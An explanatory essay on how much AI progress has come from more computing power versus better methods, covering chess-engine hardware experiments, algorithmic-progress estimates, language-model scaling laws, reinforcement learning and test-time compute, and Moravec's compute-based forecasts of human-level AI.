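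In a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill blamed much of AI's disappointing record on the "combinatorial explosion", the exponential growth in possibilities that defeated programs when researchers moved them from small problems to larger ones. He noted that the best chess programs still played like experienced amateurs. Britain cut back its AI research afterwards. Lighthill was right that faster machines could not overcome exponential growth by themselves. But a chess program can win without searching to the end of the game, as long as it judges positions well enough and looks further ahead than its opponent. Deep Blue did this in 1997 when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

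### Old programs on new machines

In chess, people can also measure how much extra hardware a worse program needs to match a better one, because they can still run old programs and every player has a rating on the same scale, called Elo. A lead of 200 Elo points means an expected score of about 76 per cent.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, slowed down Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, to estimate how well it would have played on older computers. (A hardware overhang exists when far more computing power is available than a newly found method needs.) Stockfish fell to Kasparov's rating of 2850 at about 68 million instructions per second. An Intel 486, a desktop chip released in 1994, managed about 70 million. So with the right program, a desktop computer could have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue, which had 480 special-purpose chess chips.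 The modern program's advantage shrank on still slower machines.

These results probably overstate slightly how much Stockfish's ideas contribute. Hippke kept the amount of memory constant, although very old machines had less. Stockfish's developers also test each proposed change over thousands of games on modern computers, which nobody could have done in 1994, so some of the improvement in software came from better hardware.

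In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for convincing experiments to measure that part. He discussed Hippke's results in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay that argues against predicting when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains. Christiano used the example of the 1995 computer chess championship, won by the program Fritz. He wrote that a team with modern software could have won it on about a fiftieth of the computing power Fritz used, while a team with modern hardware and the software of the time could have won it at far less than a thousandth of the computing cost.

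By that measure, hardware contributed more than software. But Christiano pointed out that software mattered more if the aim is to play as well as the programs of 2015, because nobody can practically scale up the old programs that far.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) tested how far extra computing power could improve Rebel 6, a strong chess program of the 1990s. Rebel had a rating of 2415 on a 1994 Pentium. Hippke ran it on a rented modern server with about 200 times as much computing power, where it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13. It drew 18 and lost the rest. Its rating rose 274 points, to about 2689, which was still 941 points below Stockfish's.

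A 200-fold increase in power is between seven and eight doublings, so each doubling added about 36 points on average. At that rate, Rebel would need another 26 doublings to catch up, or roughly 70 million times more power. It would need even more in practice, because each doubling helps less than the one before. For another program, Houdini 3, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added about 300 points, whereas going from two million to four million added 79. By contrast, Stockfish could match Rebel with only one eight-hundredth as much search.

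These figures also show why hardware's share of the progress in chess depends on the period measured. In Hippke's experiments it was about half over ten years but only about 22 per cent over 25 years. The longer the period, the further the old program is into the range where extra power helps it little.

The relative contributions of better methods and better hardware differ for other kinds of program. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider made the same sort of swap with programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999 did about as well as solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues review such work in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They report that between about 2001 and 2020, better methods made one common kind of planning problem 9 times faster to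 solve and a harder kind 50 times faster, while better hardware gave a 20-fold speedup. They also report that many families of algorithms hardly improved.

### Where extra power stops helping

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Mark Xu suggested that each method has a range of computing power in which adding more improves its performance, and that returns fall off steeply above that range. In his model, old and new methods perform similarly at the low end, and the main advantage of new methods is that they keep improving at much higher levels of computing power, after the old ones have levelled off.

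The chess results fit this well, since Stockfish's advantage was small on the slowest machines and enormous on fast ones. Xu's model also covers programs with almost no range. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, looked for keywords in what the user typed and filled in a prepared reply. It had nothing to search for, so a faster machine would only make it run faster, as it would a payroll program. By contrast, Rebel is a search program and would play perfect chess if it had enough time to search to the end of every game.

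Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, asked in the same discussion whether any reasonable amount of computing could make an ELIZA-style program compete with GPT-3. She also questioned an assumption that people often add to Xu's model, that someone always finds the next method soon after the hardware for it exists. If that were true, performance would rise smoothly with computing power, even though no single method improves that way, and it would make sense to treat power as the bottleneck. Carl Shulman defended a similar view, arguing that computing power had grown by many factors of ten while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, and that much of their work was adapting software to larger machines. Kosoy replied that even if the number of researchers stayed constant, they would keep finding new methods. The history of computer chess can't settle the dispute, because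 it shows how methods and hardware combined in the past but not whether the next method will arrive soon after the hardware for it.

### A limit that size does not remove

Some methods have a limit that more width or storage cannot remove. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, produces each token in one pass through its layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve in one pass only problems that fixed-depth circuits can also solve.

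Imagine five different cups in a row and a list of shuffles, each of which says how to rearrange all five. The problem is to work out where every cup ends up. For three shuffles this is easy, and a network could even store the answers. But computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no fixed-depth circuit of practical size can do it for lists of any length. If they are right, then for every transformer of this kind there is some length of list beyond which it fails in a single pass. (With four cups, oddly, a fixed number of layers would be enough.)

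The difficulty disappears if the model can write things down. It writes the order of the cups after the first shuffle, reads that back along with the second shuffle, writes the new order, and so on. Each step is simple, and a thousand shuffles take a thousand steps. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length, transformers can solve this problem and all others that need only a fixed amount of memory. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, they can solve exactly the tractable problems. These proofs require slight changes to the usual transformer design.

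Writing out the steps takes extra computation when the network runs, but spending the same computation on wider layers would not have helped. The improvement comes from a loop, a few lines of ordinary code, that feeds the network's output back in as input.

The theorem tells us only a limited amount about real networks, because it concerns lists of unlimited length and real lists are finite. A network can also combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so a thousand shuffles need only ten rounds. Doubling the number of layers could therefore square the length of list it can handle. Some other problems have no known shortcut like this. Even where suitable weights exist, training may not find them.

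Vinge made a related point without mathematics in his essay on the singularity. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He thought a faster human mind would be at most a weak kind of superhuman intelligence, and that a stronger kind would need a mind that was better as well as faster.

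Vinge's example is persuasive because speeding up the dog's mind doesn't change how it thinks. The dog has no language and cannot keep notes, so however fast it thinks, it can't build on long chains of its own conclusions as the transformer with written steps can. This is a good argument about the compute used to run a program, but it doesn't apply to the compute used to train one, because training changes the program itself. A thousand years of training on suitable data would change how the dog thinks, although how much it could improve would still depend on what the learning method can represent.

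### How fast do methods improve?

For systems that learn, researchers measure the value of a better method by how much less training compute it needs to reach the same result. A method that needs half as much has the same effect as doubling the computing power. Researchers call the fall in this requirement over time algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues estimated it from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

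L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data, and E is the error that no model could avoid. They added a term for the date, so that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N and D by constant factors. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from around 5 to 14 months. They still found that growth in computing power had contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods.

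The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The study grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by their benchmark scores and tracked the least training compute used to reach each score. That amount fell by a factor of 16 per year on the median estimate and nearly 60 on a weighted average.

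Much of the difference comes from what the two studies measured. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later study includes post-training, in which developers train the model further to follow instructions or reason through problems. It also measures catching up with existing models, which is easier than surpassing them. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the model it copied for about 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. Critics commenting on the full post added that some of the newer models' scores may come from training aimed at the benchmarks, and that models which reason at length use more compute every time they run.

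Similar figures can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that appear to confirm one another, since each implies that costs halve every 6 to 8 months. But two of them are for the cost of training a model, and the third is for the cost of running a finished one, which can fall for different reasons.

The statistics are weak too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some of these trend lines are based on only a handful of models, and that one gives an improvement of 30,000 times per year, which nobody believes. Ho and colleagues' approach assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. A critic calculated that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. The essay's author, who worked on Ho's study, calls the criticism potentially devastating,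 and guesses that the overall rate is about 10 times per year, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

### Better methods that need bigger machines

A factor of ten per year would compound to a million in six years, about the time between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 whose design is fairly similar to GPT-2's. Epoch AI offers two explanations for such large estimates: better training data, and methods whose advantage grows with scale.

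Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the first explanation by training small models with every combination of seven published designs and seven collections of text from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while better designs reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. The improvement from both together was 1.57 times per year, about half of Ho and colleagues' estimate.

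Data may matter more for small models like these, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. Patel and Han also doubt that saving compute was the main benefit of the new designs. Many of the designs kept training stable or made it fit in memory at sizes where older ones failed. In Xu's terms, these designs extended the range, and an experiment on small models can't show the value of doing so.

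Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined the second explanation. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the modern components made training less than twice as efficient. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change from the previous type of network to the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7 times. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a gain of about 22,000 times over the same period, so the tested improvements seemed to leave most of the progress unexplained.

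The LSTM, the type of network that preceded the transformer, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens. When researchers trained models of different sizes, the transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's as training compute increased.

Some algebra shows why this matters. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is a/C^α for the old method and b/C^β for the new one, where C is training compute. To match the new method at C, the old one needs

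C_old = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α).

If α and β are equal, the new method saves the same factor at every scale. If β is larger, the saving grows with C. For example, with α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the saving becomes ten times larger whenever C grows by a factor of 10,000.

Gundlach and colleagues found that changing from LSTMs to early transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets of about 10^22 FLOP, the reduction was a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else they included contributed 2.6. The combined reduction is a factor of about 3,360, and transformers and the better balance account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

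The extrapolation extends to a budget about 100,000 times larger than that of any LSTM they trained, so a small error in either exponent would change the answer a good deal. They also say that nobody has tuned LSTMs at scale as carefully as transformers, so LSTMs may look worse than they are. Other evidence points the same way, though. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and finds that some other improvements that depend on scale helped small models little or even harmed them.

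Transformers overtook LSTMs even though an LSTM can follow the five cups through a list of any length in a single reading. It updates its summary after every shuffle, which a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do. But an LSTM has to make those updates one after another. The lack of such a chain of updates makes a transformer weak on the cups, and it also lets a transformer process a whole passage at once during training and so make full use of chips that do thousands of operations in parallel.

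If most gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress partly measures how fast budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues describe a design that needs half as much compute as an ordinary transformer at every size. If developers train larger versions of it every year, its advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent annually without any new ideas, while its advantage over the ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. They estimate that for someone with only 10^16 FLOP available, a decade of better methods may have brought a 20-fold gain, which is less than the gain from hardware over the same time.

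The amount of extra power needed to make up for a poor program therefore isn't fixed, because the advantage of a better program depends on the size of the machine. A poor program wastes most of a large machine's power, but on a small machine a good program may do only slightly better. This supports Moravec's argument that researchers need powerful computers for their experiments. A researcher limited to small computers could have tried something like a transformer, seen a modest gain over the LSTM and reasonably moved on.

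## What has more training compute bought?

The transformer overtook the LSTM because it gained more from large machines. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks AI's history has repeatedly followed this pattern. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that use growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin.

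His explanation is that researchers plan as if computing power were constant. This is nearly true over a single project, and building in human knowledge brings quick improvements. Over a somewhat longer period, computation becomes so much cheaper that methods able to use more of it outperform those that rely on built-in knowledge. That knowledge can also complicate a program and make extra computation harder to use.

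Sutton's examples include speech recognition. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. Statistical methods that did far more computation beat them, and neural networks, which contain even less of this knowledge, later beat the statistical methods. He tells similar stories about chess, Go and computer vision.

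Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that gain from more computing power. A payroll program does neither, so it doesn't gain. Being general is not enough to make a method useful. The limited version of AIXI is about as general as a program can be and could use any amount of computation, but it gains so little from each extra operation that running it is impractical. People still have to find methods that improve with an amount of computation they can obtain.

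The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected within a week that human ingenuity was still needed, only in different places. Sutton himself lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision networks keep, and convolution builds in the human insight that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Deep Blue's scoring rules also contained a lot of chess knowledge. I think Sutton is right about the direction of change, but his examples don't show that people can stop supplying ideas.

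### How prediction error falls with scale

For language models, researchers can measure what extra computing power gains. They use the kind of scaling law from which Ho and colleagues started, with N for the number of weights and D for the number of training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss, L, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A/N^α is the extra loss from too few weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from too little text. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text. Some loss would remain because text often has more than one reasonable continuation. After "I would like a cup of", for example, the next word could be "tea" or "coffee", and no model can reliably predict which one the writer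 chose.

Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. For each token, the forward pass does one multiplication and one addition per weight, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022 to more than 400 models. They made a mistake, because they averaged the errors where they needed to sum them, and their fitting software stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots on a published graph, and fitted the formula again:

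L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

A model with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens of text has a loss of 2.530, which is the floor of 1.817 plus 0.357 for the shortage of weights and 0.356 for the shortage of text. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, the two terms shrink to 0.160 and 0.153, and the loss falls to 2.131. The table continues in the same way.

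| Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.530 | 0.713 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.131 | 0.314 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.955 | 0.138 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.878 | 0.061 |

Each row uses a hundred times as much compute as the one above it. Every hundredfold increase removes about 56 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss, so the loss falls by 0.40, then 0.18, then 0.08. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 50 times as much compute, however small the loss already is.

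The formula also helps to split compute between weights and text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. According to the formula, its shortage of text added 0.132 to its loss, and its shortage of weights added only 0.050. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with about the same compute, a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 0.082 for text and 0.075 for weights, so its predicted loss is 0.026 lower than Gopher's. Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher than Gopher on MMLU.

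The best ratio is about 20 training tokens per weight. The faulty fit had implied 70, which contradicted DeepMind's other two methods and how DeepMind had trained Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) made several changes to the original analysis and found that the advice still held.

The floor is less certain. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69. The corrected value is 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, which is half the amount remaining above the floor in the table's last row. That row also lies far beyond the data, since the largest model in the fit had about 16 billion weights. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) adds that the usual way of choosing starting values for these fits is entirely heuristic. The formula is a poor guide to where improvement ends, though it works well for the next few increases in scale.

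### What the loss leaves out

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose that adding numbers matters for one token in 10,000, and that learning to add raises the probability a model gives the right token from 10 to 90 per cent. The model's loss on that token falls by about 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.0002. Slightly better predictions of commas could lower the average by the same amount. Researchers could therefore forecast the loss accurately to three decimal places and still not know whether the next model will be able to add.

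OpenAI's record shows the same difficulty. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of its models on some of the company's code after their initial training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and one of the latest models about 0.76. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the actual next token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47. These losses are not comparable with those in the table, because code is more predictable than ordinary text.

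Pachocki associates each level of loss with new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning, and the model with a loss of 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. But he writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

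In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused the jump in mathematics, since almost everything about these models improves over time. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. A model that predicts human writing perfectly would also predict the mistakes in it.

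### The compute record

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so most figures are estimates by outsiders. The table gives some of them, mostly from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
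| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |

Some of these estimates are little better than guesses. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet anywhere between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations, and labels its figure for Opus 4 speculative. The overall trend is clearer. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six.

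Until 2025, the best model was usually one of the largest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs kept growing. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was bigger than most of these models but did not clearly beat smaller rivals.

GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. GPT-4.5 had used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, yet headlines announced that scaling was dead. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had thought GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

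GPT-4.5 still kept up with the trend, though. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models of 2024 to estimate how much extra pre-training usually improves test scores. Meta released them within eight months, so differences in method should be small. By that estimate, GPT-4.5 improved at least as much as expected from ten times the compute, but by then OpenAI could get larger gains for less money in other ways.

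Epoch AI counts only the final training run here. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 did. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went on experiments. Experiments were also Moravec's main reason for wanting more computing power in 1976.

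### Rewards for correct answers

Much of what OpenAI gained elsewhere came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics with known results or programs that must pass a set of tests. A common version works like this:

1. A model that has finished pre-training makes several attempts at a problem and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
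3. The training program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. It changes the weights to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.
5. It repeats this with new problems.

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts score 0.75 and the others −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which pre-training provides. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that results from mid-2023 first convinced him that the company could scale up this kind of training.

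The Chinese company DeepSeek published the clearest early measurement of the gains from more training compute in January 2025. It applied reinforcement learning to its V3 model without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's share of correct answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek later put the cost of training its finished reasoning model, R1, at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for V3's final training run. Neither figure includes earlier experiments.

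Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer who spends $2 million on later training could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million. The estimate is rough, is based on limited data, and varies from one test to another.

Researchers disagree about whether training with rewards adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues gave models up to several hundred attempts at each problem. The original models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with rewards, which suggests that they could already produce the correct reasoning. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original failed on every attempt. A gain in reliability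 alone still has large practical value, because people asking a question usually want one good answer.

### More computation for each answer

A trained model can also do better if it uses more compute on each question. It can reason longer before it answers, or try several times and choose among the results.

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and a checker can recognise a correct answer, ten independent attempts will succeed at least once 65 per cent of the time, and fifty attempts 99.5 per cent. Bradley Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that a model which fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real software faults in one attempt fixed 56 per cent when given 250 attempts. Attempts by the same model tend to fail in similar ways, so the actual gains are smaller than they would be if the attempts were independent. When nobody can check the answers, the most common one can be used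 instead. DeepSeek's system reached 86.7 per cent on AIME by using the most common of 64 answers, which took 64 times as much computation as a single answer.

Results usually rise by similar amounts each time the computation multiplies by a constant factor, so each further gain takes more computation than the last. OpenAI's o3, from December 2024, is a well-known example. *o3 is important, but not because of benchmarks* reports that it scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, and 87 per cent at its highest setting, which used about 172 times as much computation.

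A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for the compute to run it every time it answers. A method that makes each answer a hundred times more expensive may be worthwhile for an open problem in mathematics but not for a recipe. The cost of a given result falls as models improve. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its November 2026 model beats its GPT-6 Astra of two months earlier on a test of professional work for less than a third of the cost. The company made this comparison itself, and part of the saving comes from lower prices.

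### Is scaling running out?

Training text is finite, which is one reason to expect a limit. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pre-training as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI had estimated earlier that year that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, a model trained on all of it would have 15 trillion weights and need about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about 54 times the estimate for Grok 4, and compute growing fivefold a year would reach it in about two and a half years.

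The limit is not sharp. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that developers can train a model on the same text up to about four times with little loss of value, and that further repetition soon stops helping. Models can also generate training material for one another, and reinforcement learning trains them on their own attempts at tasks, which requires no new human text. But developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight because small models are cheaper to run, and this uses up the text sooner.

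Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning can make up for lost growth in pre-training only for a limited time. Pre-training corrects a model at every token, whereas reinforcement learning may give it only a single mark of right or wrong after a long attempt at a problem. Ord estimated that this cuts the information a model can gain from an hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million. Turing had the same complaint about rewards and punishments.

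He also compared two graphs that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundred times more computation per answer raised its AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. At those rates, reinforcement learning would need to grow about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in computation per answer. The early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because developers started from almost nothing. In Epoch AI's illustration, a tenfold increase raises its cost from $2 million to $20 million, as much as pre-training, and the next raises it to $200 million. Epoch AI cites an estimate of one tenfold increase every four months, and in September 2025 it expected that pace to last little more than a year.

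Ord's figures come from one early model on one exam, so the exact ratios may not hold for later systems. But his main point doesn't depend on them, because a part of the budget can grow quickly only while it is small. Epoch AI drew a different conclusion from the same fact, expecting developers to return to larger training runs once the easy gains from reinforcement learning were gone.

The evidence from 2026 mostly fits that expectation. In thezvi's reading of OpenAI's figures, the loss after pre-training hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss fell steeply. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees this as confirmation that pre-training still brings gains, though it attracts less attention than reinforcement learning.

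From the outside, training runs also appear to have grown. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 processors for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. If these were Nvidia's GB200 chips running at a third of their peak speed, the training would have taken very roughly 6 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat more than Grok 4 used. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next model to need 400,000 processors.

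OpenAI's graph may be unreliable. The company changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which may distort comparisons with earlier models, and it measured the loss on a small amount of text. Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts this. Microsoft has since tested its own MAI-2 model on the same text, with the same tokens, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that the graph reflects something peculiar to OpenAI's models, but the older figures could still be flawed.

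Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute, because the published graph plots them only by date. OpenAI attributes the fall in losses in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, but does not separate the effects of the two. So pre-training was still improving at the end of 2026, but we can't say how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

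Some critics accept that scaling will bring further gains but doubt that it will lead to human-level thinking. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research, with bigger computers. He did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He said that models generalise much worse than people, and described one that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when someone points out the second. A few days later he said that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing.

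Many researchers shared this doubt. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. The survey predates most of the gains from reinforcement learning. The question was also about reaching general intelligence, so a respondent who expected decades of useful improvement from scaling could still answer "very unlikely".

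### Do language models follow the Bitter Lesson?

Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's essay, but Sutton has doubts about language models. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he told Patel that these models do use massive computation, but that they also absorb a huge amount of human knowledge and may reach the limits of the available text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach built on human knowledge losing in the end.

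Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Once in use, he said, the model gets no signal about which response was right, and an unexpected result does not change its weights. Patel replied that a model can notice a mistake in its own reasoning and start again, but Sutton did not count this as learning from what happens in the world.

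Patel accepted that most future computation will go into learning from experience, but saw no reason this learning should not start from a language model. Sutton answered that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods later. He said this had always turned out badly in practice, because people became attached to the knowledge they had built in.

The results in Go support Sutton. The first AlphaGo learned from human games before playing against itself, and it lost 100 games to 0 to AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. But even random moves in Go end in a win for one side, so an untrained network gets useful rewards from the start. A network that produces random characters would practically never write a correct proof, so it would get almost no rewards to learn from. Training on human text first, as in DeepSeek's experiment, lets a network succeed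 often enough to learn from rewards.

Progress in mathematics and programming since then supports Patel's view that a language model is a workable starting point. But Sutton had already set mathematics apart, because a system can calculate the consequences of its assumptions there, while in the physical world it has to find out by trying. A proof can be checked within minutes, but someone who trains a system to run a company or raise a child may wait years for the result and still not know which decision caused it.

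## Can the arrival of human-level AI be dated from the growth of computing power?

Nobody can say how long it will take to find a way of training a system to run a company. Computing power is easier to predict, because it has grown along a fairly regular curve for decades. For fifty years, people have used that curve to date the arrival of human-level AI, in three steps:

1. Estimate how much computing power human-level thinking needs.
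2. Extend the trend in how much power people can afford.
3. Read off the year in which the trend reaches the estimate.

If R is the power needed, C is the power available in year t₀, and d is the number of years in which power doubles, then

year = t₀ + d × log₂(R/C).

The estimated date depends on the logarithm of R, so it is not very sensitive to errors in R. If power doubles every year, an estimate of R that is ten times too low makes the date only 3.3 years too early, and one that is a thousand times too low makes it ten years too early. But the formula has no term for the program, so it dates only the hardware. Using it to date human-level AI requires the bottleneck claim, that programs will follow once the power is there.

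### What Moravec predicted

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described how his predicted dates had changed since the 1970s. The table combines his account with a passage from his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
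| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with funding like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The date in the last row is more than 45 years later than the date in the first. Between those two forecasts, Moravec's estimate of the brain's power rose a hundredfold, but this explains only about a decade of the delay, since he reckoned that the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every ten years. The main reason for the delay was that nobody would buy AI researchers a billion-dollar machine, so his later date depended on when that much computing power would become cheap.

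His hardware forecasts from 1988 were good. In 2004, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that performed more than 10^13 operations per second and cost about $6 million. A graphics card that Nvidia sold for $699 in 2017 was about as fast.

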